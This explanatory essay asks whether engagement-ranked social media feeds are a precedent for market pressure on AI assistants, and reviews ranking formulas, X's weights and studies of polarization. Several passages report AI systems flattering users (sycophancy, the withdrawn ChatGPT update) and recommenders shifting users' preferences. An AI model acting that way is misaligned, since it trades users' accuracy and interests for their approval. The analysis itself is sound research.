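# Engagement-Optimized Social Media Feeds as a Precedent for How Markets Shape AI Assistants

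## What are engagement-optimized recommender systems, and what are they said to be a precedent for?

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a very large stock to show a given person. The items can be posts, videos, films, products or accounts to follow. Recommender systems choose what appears in Facebook's feed, on YouTube's homepage and in the rows of titles on Netflix. A search engine does a related job, but it works from a query. Someone who opens a social media app usually types nothing, so the platform has almost complete control over what comes up first.

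For roughly fifteen years, the largest social media platforms have relied on *engagement-based ranking*, ordering a feed mainly by how likely the user is to click, comment on or otherwise react to each item. Usage and revenue grew, and so did complaints that ranked feeds were compulsive, spread misinformation and hurt teenagers. Some people who work on AI describe these feeds as an early case of *misaligned* AI, meaning AI that pursues a goal at odds with what people want from it. Others treat them as a precedent, arguing that if markets produced that result with social media, they may do the same with AI assistants such as ChatGPT, whose developers also learn from what users return to and approve of.

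### Terms

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop where academics and staff from seven large platforms shared what they knew. It defines *engagement* as an action a user takes on an item, such as a click, like, comment, share or time spent watching. Someone who watches a video to the end has engaged with it, whether or not they are glad they did. *Retention* is whether users keep choosing to come back, and platforms often measure it by daily active users.

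Companies care more about retention and revenue than about any single click, but they rank posts by engagement because it gives them feedback on every post within seconds. As Arvind Narayanan explains in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a goal like "keep users happy for years" doesn't help the software decide which post to show someone right now, and nobody has a good way to trace the long-term effect of one such decision. Engineers know that engagement is a proxy for these long-term goals. Facebook found, for example, that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year.

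*Revealed preferences* are what people's behavior suggests they want, and *stated preferences* are what they say they want when asked. Someone who plans to eat healthily but finishes a bag of potato chips has a stated preference for healthy food and a revealed preference for chips. Netflix's 2006 prize competition used customers' film ratings, which are stated preferences, but according to *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022), the company later found revealed preferences more useful for its business and turned to engagement, then retention.

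In economics, an *externality* is a harm that falls on people other than the buyer and seller, like noise from a bar that keeps the neighbors awake. An *internality* is a harm that people do to themselves through limited self-control or foresight, like staying up for one more episode and working poorly the next day. A feed could plausibly cause both. A user who scrolls until 2 a.m. suffers an internality, while a user who enjoys a false story about an election and passes it on may harm only other people, which is an externality.

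The difference affects what a company can learn about its own product. Platforms judge most changes with an *A/B test*, which gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares their behavior. If a change leaves people feeling worse, some of them will use the app less, and a long enough test can detect that. Damage to a country's politics affects both groups in the test, as well as people who never joined the platform. Narayanan concludes that user experiments cannot measure this sort of harm even in theory, so a well-meaning company that relied only on them would miss it.

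### From chronological to ranked feeds

Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006, when its internal data suggested that growth had stalled. Until then, users had to visit their friends' profiles to see what was new. Kessler (2026) recounts in *How Facebook's News Feed introduced the age of the algorithm* that tens of thousands of users joined a group demanding the old design back, and some protested outside the company's office. Mark Zuckerberg half-apologized but kept the feed, because the company could see that people were spending more time on the site. The industry would again apply the lesson that users' behavior after a change can contradict what they say about it.

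According to HuffPost's timeline, Facebook showed updates chronologically after a redesign in March 2009, then switched the default in October 2009 to an algorithmic order that favored popular or engaging posts. Some users protested that change too. In 2010, Facebook still ranked posts with a short formula whose weights engineers set by hand, but machine learning soon replaced it. By 2013, a typical user had about 1,500 possible stories a day, and Facebook selected around 300 to show based on predicted interest, according to the engineer in charge, cited in Scientific American's *Why is THAT in my News Feed?*.

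In 2012, YouTube changed its existing recommender system to favor videos that kept people watching instead of those that attracted clicks. In its announcement, YouTube conceded that the old system had rewarded titillating thumbnails. The company took longer watching as a sign that viewers were "happier with the content they've found", but it offered no survey to support this inference from revealed preference. The change did benefit the business. Cunningham and colleagues report that clicks fell in the short term but retention rose in the long term.

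Twitter and Instagram followed in 2016. In February, Twitter began putting selected tweets at the top of the timeline, at first only for users who opted in and later by default. Fortune (2016) reported that Transport for London told its followers it would post fewer minor alerts, since alerts shown out of order are of little use to commuters. Instagram announced its change in March in *See Posts you Care About First in your Feed* (2016), on the grounds that people were missing 70 percent of their feeds, and Owen (2016) reported that it reached all users in June. The same year, ByteDance launched TikTok, which was built around its algorithm rather than a network of friends. LinkedIn also began ranking posts by predicted engagement, as did Reddit in 2021.

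Instagram had a real reason to rank its feed. Once people follow more accounts than they can keep up with, any order leaves some posts unseen, and a purely chronological feed favors whoever posts most. But experiments show that ranking also holds people's attention. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram over three months. Twitter kept a *holdout*, a group of users left for years without the ranked timeline, and those users saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day. Cunningham and colleagues, who collected these figures, caution that the experiments test each platform's full ranking system, which contains much besides predicted engagement, so they don't isolate the effect of the engagement predictions.

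Content from friends has since become a small part of what users see. In November 2025 a US federal court found that Americans spend 17 percent of their time on Facebook, and 7 percent of their time on Instagram, looking at content from friends, SpaceDaily reported. The judge, James Boasberg, was deciding whether Facebook's owner Meta held an illegal monopoly, and he rejected the government's claim that the apps had got worse. He found it "impossible to believe" that consumers would prefer the versions of a decade ago, according to excerpts in Lima-Strong (2025), *Key Excerpts*. This is a serious objection to the assumption that the feeds are simply bad for their users. But much of the evidence in the case was about how long people use each app and where they go when one is down, and a critic who thinks feeds exploit weak self-control would expect the same behavior.

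### The argument from precedent

People who invoke social media as a warning about AI rarely set out the whole argument. Written as premises, it runs as follows.

1. Social media platforms optimized their feeds for engagement.
2. Doing so caused harm, to users or to others.
3. Markets rewarded the harm, or at least failed to correct it.
4. AI assistants receive similar feedback, in the form of usage and approval.
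5. No difference between feeds and assistants breaks the inference from one to the other.

The conclusion is that market pressure will push AI assistants toward harming people as well.

Even premise 1 needs qualifying. Cunningham and colleagues point out that "platforms maximize X" can refer to a goal for the whole company, a team's target for the next six to twelve months, the test a new feature must pass in its first week or two, or a term in the formula that ranks posts. A company can aim to increase daily active users while using predicted clicks to rank posts. Most platforms also give weight to measures of quality, which somewhat reduces engagement in the short term, so they optimize mainly but not only for engagement.

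The incentives behind premise 3 are easier to see. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), an expert report on the design of recommender systems, notes that platforms reward product teams for short-term gains in usage and that investors reward companies that deliver large audiences to advertisers. More use also generates more data for targeting ads. These incentives don't establish harm, because if premise 2 is false, a market with the same incentives is working properly.

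### Early proponents, and Shah's objection

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a dramatic version of the case in *Human Compatible*, his October 2019 book on controlling AI. Feed algorithms typically maximize the chance that a user clicks, and Russell argued that they do this better by changing users than by learning what users like and showing it to them. In his account, it is easier to pick things that predictable users will click on, and users with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm learns to push users toward extreme views. Russell listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

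Russell makes two claims here, and the evidence for them differs a lot. The first is that a system of this type would gain by shifting users' preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), which Russell later wrote with Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, argues that systems trained on long-horizon goals have a direct incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. The long horizon is essential, because software that scores each post on the chance of an immediate click gains nothing by giving up a click today to change what the user prefers next year. YouTube's 2012 target did count videos beyond the next one, but a viewing session is much shorter than the time it takes to change someone's politics. The second claim is that deployed feeds were already changing people in this way, with consequences for whole democracies. Russell would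 need measurements of users to support this claim, because an argument about incentives doesn't show that feeds had this effect.

Vendrov and Nixon made a similar argument in a 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. They wrote that recommender systems are optimized for metrics that are easy to measure but only weakly related to what users care about. They wanted systems that would recommend what a person would choose with more information and more time to think. They estimated, without much confidence, that if better-aligned feeds made the time people spend on them 1 percent better, the gain would be about a million years of healthy life annually.

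They were fairly hopeful about markets, which later uses of the comparison tend to leave out. They argued that companies had not already fixed the problem, even though users would benefit, because the research was hard and a solution would be a public good. Other firms could copy it, so no single firm had enough reason to fund it. They expected heavy investment once someone showed that aligned recommenders were practical and profitable, and based on that model, they called aligned recommenders "inevitable". They gave about a 30 percent chance that their model was wrong in a way that would dramatically undermine the analysis.

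The post opened by blaming recommender systems for addiction, damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalization. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, checked the post's supporting links in a comment. Two were news articles, which he set aside as unreliable. One was a study of what users believe about Facebook's algorithm, and where it touched on relationships, it described people using Facebook to maintain them. The last found that phones reduce cognitive capacity, but email could cause that as easily as a feed. Shah said he was "pretty unconvinced that there even is a major problem with recommender systems", and equally unconvinced that there wasn't one. He also worried that without a clear problem to fix, nobody can tell whether a given change to a feed will help or hurt.

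Vendrov and Nixon accepted the criticism. On October 18, 2021, they added a note saying that the evidence for concrete harms from recommender systems was "quite weak and speculative" and that their main argument did not strongly depend on it. This seems right, because their main argument was that feeds are a good place to practice aligning AI, and one can practice on a system that is merely mediocre. The argument from precedent, however, does depend on harm from ranking. If ranking did no harm, markets did not reward a harmful practice, and there is no precedent to worry about. Shah's objection therefore challenges the most important premise of the argument from precedent, but it was a judgment on the evidence cited in one post and leaves open what better studies would find.

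Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, called social media feeds "an example of misaligned AI" in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025). He wrote that their algorithms clearly understand users' short-term preferences and serve them by "exploiting something in your brain that overrides your long-term preference". That is a claim about internalities, and Altman cited no study for it. Techdirt's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future* makes the same charge against OpenAI, arguing that the company's business model demands maximum engagement and so leads inevitably to *sycophancy*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The claim that this is inevitable depends on premises 4 and 5, that the feedback is similar and that no difference matters, and both need an argument.

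### A weak and a strong reading

Some of the disagreement arises because people use the same name for two different conclusions. On the weak reading, social media shows that markets *can* reward a harmful product for years. One good example is enough to support this, so the weak reading needs only premises 1 to 3, and only for some platforms and some harms. It adds little to what was already known from cigarettes. Social media feeds would add a mechanism closer to that of AI assistants, in which software learns from people's reactions and serves a company that profits when they return.

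The strong reading is that markets *will* reward harmful AI. It requires all five premises, and the fifth is especially vulnerable because a single relevant difference between feeds and assistants could defeat it. For example, people may pay for assistants though they never paid for feeds, or they may notice bad advice sooner than they notice time wasted on a feed. Someone can therefore accept the weak reading and still reject the strong one.

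Premise 1 depends on how a feed turns predictions into a ranking. Premise 2 depends on whether ranked feeds increase polarization and misinformation, and whether social media harms teenagers' mental health. Premise 3 depends on what investors, advertisers, users and regulators did as evidence of harm came in. Premise 4 depends on how developers use ratings and usage data in training, including for the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it flattered users, and on what happens to models and users when approval becomes the target. Premise 5 depends on where the comparison between feeds and assistants fails. The strong reading also implies that AI companies will be reluctant to accept an *alignment tax*, the extra cost, delay or lost performance of making a system safe rather than merely marketable.

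## How does a feed turn predicted engagement into a ranking?

A large platform may have billions of items it could show, but someone who opens the app will look at only a few dozen. Moehring and colleagues divide the selection into four stages. Moderation removes whatever breaks the platform's rules. Candidate generation uses fast methods that need little computation to find posts the user might care about. Ranking gives each candidate a score. Re-ranking then adjusts the order for other reasons, such as keeping one account from filling the screen.

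Most of the arguments about feeds concern the ranking stage. A machine learning model looks at the user's history and at a candidate post, and estimates the probability that this user will take each of several actions on it. The platform then combines these estimates using a *value function*, a formula that multiplies each predicted action by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a comment × probability of a comment) + …

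The software sorts the candidates by score, shows the top ones and records what the user does. The next version of the model is trained on those records, so it learns mostly from posts that earlier versions ranked highly.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a platform gives a like a weight of 1, a comment 10 and a share 20. Post A is a friend's holiday photo, and post B is an argument about politics.

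| | Like (weight 1) | Comment (weight 10) | Share (weight 20) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.50 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 + 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.25 |

The user is twice as likely to like the photo, but the argument ranks much higher because the user is more likely to comment on it or share it. The formula cannot distinguish friendly comments from furious ones.

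Now suppose the platform also predicts whether the user would say yes if asked "do you want to see this?", and gives that prediction a weight of 5. If the probability is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, A gains 3.50 and B gains 1.50. With the predictions about likes, comments and shares unchanged, A now leads by 4.00 to 2.75. Any weight above 1.875 on the new prediction would have put A first, so the ranking depends on how much weight the company gives stated preferences.

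Platforms do use terms like this one. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were using surveys about individual posts. Few users answer these surveys, so the platform trains a model to predict what everyone else would have said. One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real answers, so the 0.7 and 0.3 in my example seem too confident. Even weak predictions can be useful, though. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users would call them "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent.

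### What platforms disclose about their signals

X, formerly Twitter, has published far more about its formula than its competitors. A document published with its first code release in 2023 gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like, or 150 times if the post's author then engaged with the reply. An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that negative feedback, such as marking a post "not interested", also carried a high weight, and argued that this was good because it let users teach the feed what they didn't want. Some terms in the code were unrelated to predicted engagement. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that the 2023 releases multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else.

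Bekavac and Mayer mainly studied the code that X released in September 2025. The code gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, predicts 15 kinds of engagement for each, and computes a weighted sum of the predictions. But the release set all 30 weights to zero, and X did not publish the configuration containing the real values. Outsiders could therefore see which actions X predicted but not which ones raised a post's score.

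X published a rewritten system in January 2026. The trade publication PPC Land reported that X had removed "every single hand-engineered feature", leaving a model built on Grok, X's large language model, to learn from each user's engagement history. But X still chose by hand how to weight the model's predictions. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X added its working weights to the public code on August 13, 2026. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of that code, the model makes about sixty predictions per post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and reporting the post −234.

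The weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will act, not the number of likes or reports a post already has. Many readers missed this, divided 234 by 0.5, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are very rare, so they need a large weight to have any effect. If a viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of liking a post and a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting it, the possible like adds 0.025 to the score and the possible report subtracts 0.023, so the two roughly cancel.

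After adding up a post's score, X multiplies it by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow the account that posted it. An author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5 percent of its score, and the third keeps 43.75 percent. X also occasionally moves a post from a small account up to about fifteen slots from the top, to find out whether people like it.

The weights also change over time, and the order of posts depends only on how they compare with each other. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of a release from after November 24, 2026, lists five values for "not interested" since August, from −43.2 to −55.72. The weight of a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the "not interested" penalty fell from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times. Anyone who treats a single weight as evidence of a company's intentions can therefore easily get the direction of a change wrong.

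A drawback of publishing the weights is that people who post for a living adapt to them. Four days after the August release, *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) relayed advice about how to work within the system. Mick reports that X has since begun labeling posts designed to attract replies and that, according to a note in the code, predicted replies to such posts no longer count, although one switch needed to confirm that this is live isn't public.

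The other large platforms describe their signals in words. Moehring and colleagues report that, as of March 2025, Meta said Facebook and Instagram predict how likely users are to tap, watch or otherwise respond to an item. TikTok's two main measures were retention and time spent, and it predicted likes, comments and watching. EU law requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language, and the largest must offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user.

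Ranking is also starting to merge with the technology behind AI assistants. Mark Zuckerberg said on Meta's fourth-quarter 2025 earnings call that the company was "working on merging LLMs with the recommendation systems" behind its apps and ads. In X's 2025 code, Grok could label posts as spam, low quality or "slop". A language model could in principle tell a friendly thread from a hostile one, which the formula in my example could not. But Bekavac and Mayer found no definitions of these labels in the release, so outsiders can't check what counts as low quality.

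### How companies choose the weights

A company that wants to keep its users for years still has to decide whether a comment is worth ten likes or thirty. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels of objective, which are easiest to understand by following one proposed change, such as a higher weight on comments, through all of them.

The weight belongs to the *value function objective*, which can contain only things the software can predict for a single post. To find out whether the change is worth making, engineers run a short A/B test and look at the *launch objective*, which consists of clicks, posts viewed and measures of quality. The team that made the change may also have a *holdback objective*, which it measures over a longer period against a holdout group. The highest-level objective is the *topline objective*, such as daily active users, revenue or the share of views going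 to posts that break the rules.

Each level is supposed to serve the one above it, but the levels are only loosely connected. A launch test can end before most of the effect has appeared. When Facebook gave some users a mostly chronological feed in an earlier experiment, time spent was down by only 3 percent after ten days, but it was still falling when the experiment stopped. The three-month experiment in 2020 found a far larger drop. Companies also can't just calculate the weights that would keep the most users. Testing weights properly requires many large, long experiments, so platforms can try only a few of the possible combinations. It is easier to look at which past actions went along with staying, but people who comment a lot differ from other people in ways unrelated to the feed. The workshop's participants agreed on a rule of thumb that actions which take effort or intention, like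 a long comment or a bookmark, better predict whether someone will return than a quick tap does, but they had no agreed method for turning this into numbers.

In 2012, YouTube moved from clicks toward watch time, changing its value function to serve a higher objective, retention. Suppose 30 percent of viewers would click a video with a lurid thumbnail and abandon it after 20 seconds, while 10 percent would click a plainer one and watch for eight minutes. Ranking by clicks puts the first video on top. Ranking by expected watch time reverses the order, because the first video's expected watch time is 6 seconds and the second's is 48. YouTube used both measures together. It later added predicted answers to satisfaction surveys, which suggests that it did not find watch time sufficient either.

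In its best-known change, Facebook reorganized its feed in 2018 around what it called "meaningful social interactions". The new formula gave more weight to ways people respond to each other, such as comments and reshares, and less to passive reading and watching. This was in line with the rule of thumb, since a comment takes more effort than a click. The measured benefits to users were slight. In a holdback test that year, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5 percent. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and a group that had gone six months without it.

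Effort turned out to be a poor guide for some subjects. People write long comments when they are angry, and workshop participants said that quality and engagement conflicted most for posts about politics and health. Zuckerberg had described a similar pattern in 2018, writing that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Predicted comments can be a good sign for a baby photo but a bad one for a post about an election, and Facebook took about three years to put that distinction into its formula. In 2021, it stopped counting predicted comments or shares when ranking political posts. Two other platforms at the workshop had also changed how they rank political and health content.

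### When behavior misleads a well-meaning platform

The problem would remain even if platforms did not sell advertising, which gives them a reason to ignore what users say they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show this in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* by imagining a platform that cares only about making its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. Such a platform is like a party host who keeps refilling a bowl of chips because the guests keep emptying it.

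Their model divides a user into two selves. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. "System 2" thinks ahead, and the authors treat its preferences as the user's real ones. The user sees one item after another, and four quantities determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as system 2 is interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
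- *q*, the *span*, is the probability after each item that system 2 still wants more.
- *p*, the *moreishness*, is the probability that an item hooks system 1, which makes the user go on to the next item whether or not system 2 wants to.

A session has two phases. In the first, system 2 is enjoying itself. This lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each is worth *v* − *W* after subtracting the value of the time. In the second phase system 2 has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to hook system 1. This adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each costs *W*. The expected length of a session and its expected benefit to the user are therefore:

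length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

System 2 also decides whether the user opens the app. If it can tell that the benefit would be negative, the user doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero.

To illustrate the trap, suppose *v* is 3, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8, so the user really wants five items. The platform then tries increasingly moreish content.

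| Moreishness (*p*) | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

A platform that takes longer sessions as a sign of happier users will count each increase in session length as a success, until a heavy user suddenly deletes the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest sessions always gives the user exactly zero benefit. In this example, that happens at fifteen items.

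Session length can also rise because the content holds system 2's interest for longer. If the platform keeps *p* at 0 and finds content good enough that the user wants nine items, the session is nine items long and the benefit is 18. At a moreishness of 0.8, the session is also nine items long, but the benefit is 6. The platform can't distinguish the two cases by session length.

The paper's main general result applies to any range of content a platform can choose from. If the content that maximizes engagement is worse for the user than the best content available, it must be more moreish, or have a longer span and a lower value per item, or both. The second case can occur even when the viewer has perfect self-control. A series of ten instructional videos will keep someone watching longer than one short video that answers the question, and a viewer who needs the answer will watch all ten if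 the feed offers nothing better.

In the model, maximizing engagement provably comes close to maximizing the user's benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. For example, if *p* never exceeds 0.05 and values stay within 0.1 of 3, a user whose best possible session is five items long, with a benefit of around 10, loses at most about 1.2 by getting the most engaging content instead. Whether engagement-based ranking serves users well therefore depends on the content, and a platform can find out what its content is like only by collecting some other kind of data. It could ask people how long they want to spend on the app and compare the answers with how long they do spend. In the row of the table with 14 items viewed, users would say they wanted to view five.

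The model favors platforms by assuming that users correctly forecast their own benefit and stay away when it would be negative. The platform can therefore use up everything they gain from the app but can't, on average, leave them worse off than if it didn't exist. People who misjudge how an evening of scrolling will go, or who have formed a habit, could end up worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues leave habit out, noting that in formal models of addiction, past consumption can change what a person gets from the next dose. The model also shows only that behavior *can* mislead, and how much it does so on a real feed has to be measured.

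### An audit of Twitter's feed

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, took such a measurement between February 11 and 27, 2023. They recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, while a screen hid them from view. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all of these tweets, mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they reported what emotions its author expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also reported the tweet's leaning, whether it was hostile to their political opponents, and how it affected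 their view of each side.

The differences below are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings vary from tweet to tweet. By the usual convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (0.47 SD), anxiety (0.23) and sadness (0.22) than those in the chronological feed. They were also more partisan (0.24) and more hostile to the other side (0.24). After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents (−0.17) and slightly better about their own side (0.08). Among political tweets alone, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75 SD.

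One of the team's preregistered predictions was that the algorithm's tweets would leave people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because Twitter had tested the algorithm for its effect on retention. Readers did feel happier (0.12), but also angrier (0.27), sadder (0.09) and more anxious (0.12), which suggests that a feed can bring people back by intensifying both pleasant and unpleasant emotions.

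Users slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm chose, rating them 0.06 SD higher than the chronological ones. But they rated its political tweets 0.18 SD lower than the political tweets in the chronological feed. Since people use Twitter more with the ranked feed than without it, revealed and stated preferences agreed weakly overall and disagreed on politics. This is evidence for the kind of error Kleinberg and colleagues describe in one part of the feed, but against the idea that engagement ranking fills the whole feed with things people don't want.

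However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the engagement weights. Twitter's algorithmic feed also included tweets from accounts people didn't follow, which the chronological feed left out. Some of the difference could therefore come from where the tweets were found rather than how Twitter scored them.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted to see. For each participant, they pooled the roughly twenty tweets from both feeds, scored each one 1, 0 or −1 for "yes", "indifferent" or "no", and kept the top ten. This stated-preference feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's, almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common as before. Compared with Twitter's feed, it did not significantly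 change how readers felt about either side. People seem to choose tweets they agree with when they choose deliberately, which is a drawback of relying on users' stated preferences to fix political feeds.

Breaking ties differently may avoid this problem. The scale had only three values, so many tweets were tied, and the researchers had broken the ties at random. When they instead favored tweets without hostility to political opponents, hostile content fell sharply and the share of tweets from the reader's own side did not rise. But that rule relies on a judgment about what is good for society that users had not made. The pool of twenty tweets was also tiny, and the algorithm had picked about half of them. A platform with thousands of candidates might find civil posts from the other side that people would be glad to read.

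The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and X has since replaced the ranking system that the study audited. *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026) reported in August 2026 on newer research with similar results. Milli and colleagues also asked for reactions immediately after each tweet, so they could not tell whether the bad feelings last, and longer experiments on Facebook and Instagram have not found that they do. The study may also understate how ranking affects what people write. If Twitter users had learned to write angrier tweets because the algorithm rewarded them, those tweets would have appeared in the chronological feed too, and the comparison would have missed the change.

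## Do engagement-ranked feeds increase polarization and misinformation?

The charge that ranked feeds damage politics combines three claims, about what ranking shows people, whether it changes their attitudes, and whether it explains national trends. A feed can show people angrier posts without making them dislike their political opponents more. It can also make its users more hostile without being the reason a whole country has become more hostile. Critics and defenders of the platforms both tend to treat evidence on one of these claims as if it settled the others.

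Most of the research on attitudes concerns *affective polarization*, which is dislike of the opposing political side rather than disagreement over policy. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", a scale from 0 to 100 degrees on which people rate how warmly they feel toward each party's supporters.

### What ranking shows people

The audit by Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithm picked angrier and more partisan tweets than a chronological feed. Other evidence suggests why ranking by predicted engagement might favor such posts. Cunningham and colleagues cite Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), who found that Facebook and Twitter users shared posts about the opposing political side about twice as often as posts about their own. They also cite a 2019 internal Facebook analysis, which found that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly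 more likely to be low quality on the company's own scale.

If engagement ranking increases polarization and misinformation, removing it should reduce them. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested this during the 2020 US election, in a partnership between academics and Facebook's owner, Meta. From September 24 to December 23, the researchers gave a random sample of consenting users a feed with the newest posts first, while a control group kept the usual ranking. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school at Guess's university.

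In this three-month experiment, people with chronological feeds spent less time on Facebook and Instagram. On Facebook, their exposure to uncivil content also fell by almost half. But the share of content from untrustworthy sources, meaning those that fact-checkers had flagged at least twice, rose by 70 percent on Facebook and 20 percent on Instagram. Even if Facebook users viewed 20 percent fewer posts, matching the drop in time spent, they would still have seen about 36 percent more posts from untrustworthy sources.

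Switching off engagement ranking in the Facebook experiment did not reduce falsehoods, even though the ranking is thought to spread them. One reason is that the chronological feed also dropped Facebook's quality measures, which included labels from fact-checkers, as Cunningham and colleagues note. A chronological feed would also favor untrustworthy pages that post a lot. The experiment doesn't show what effect Facebook's engagement predictions would have had without the quality measures to limit them.

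Facebook was also not running its normal ranking system at the time. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to slow the spread of inflammatory posts and false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, argued that Guess's team should have accounted for these changes. In a separate dataset from Meta, they found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views was about 24 percent lower between November 3, 2020 and March 8, 2021. That period covers roughly seven of the experiment's thirteen weeks. They concluded that the emergency changes might explain a considerable part of the ranked feed's advantage, and that readers could wrongly infer that Facebook's everyday algorithm reduces misinformation.

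It's hard to check this because the public has descriptions of only 12 of the 63 measures, from a leaked congressional memo that Dean Jackson helped write. In *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (2024), Jackson explains that some measures demoted posts in proportion to how likely Facebook's software rated them to be hate speech or incitement. Another demoted posts containing keywords about voter fraud, and Facebook withdrew it on November 30, with more than three weeks of the experiment left. According to Jackson, the researchers stood by their process and results, and said they had warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. They had also acknowledged in the original paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results.

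The criticism weakens the finding about untrustworthy content but probably doesn't reverse it. The chronological feed had 70 percent more of this content, which means the ranked feed had about 41 percent less. If the emergency measures cut the ranked feed's share by the full 24 percent throughout the experiment and didn't affect the chronological feed, the ranked feed would still have had about 22 percent less without them. This estimate is rough because the two datasets define untrustworthy sources differently, and Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge of false claims after the election could have hidden part of the measures' effect.

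### Whether feeds change attitudes

After three months, the people with chronological feeds were not significantly less polarized than the control group in their feelings about the other side or their positions on issues. They also didn't differ in voter turnout or knowledge of the election (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). Two other experiments in the same project changed Facebook's feed without a detectable effect on affective polarization. One removed all reshared posts, which reduced both political news and untrustworthy content. The other, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users.

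These large, careful experiments are strong evidence against the idea that a few months of Facebook's ranking makes people much more hostile. But everyone in them had already been using a ranked feed, often for years, and removing the ranking may not undo the effects it had already had.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching from a chronological feed to a ranked one and the reverse. In 2023, X let users choose between the two, and about a quarter of the participants were already using the chronological feed. The researchers, working without X's cooperation, randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

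Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved political opinions to the right. Compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. On an index of all the questions about policy and current news, the shift was 0.12 SD. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had an effect of only 0.02 SD, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an opposite shift of 0.12 SD.

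The likely explanation is that the ranked feed changed whom people followed. It showed about 20 percent more conservative posts, 3 percent more liberal posts and 27 percent more posts from political activists than the chronological feed, but 58 percent fewer posts from news organizations. People who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists. Those accounts would still appear if the user later went back to a chronological feed, because switching off the algorithm doesn't unfollow anyone. If something similar happened on Facebook, the 2020 experiment would have missed it. However, Gauthier and colleagues could not fully rule out another explanation, that people who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed react differently from people who had kept the default.

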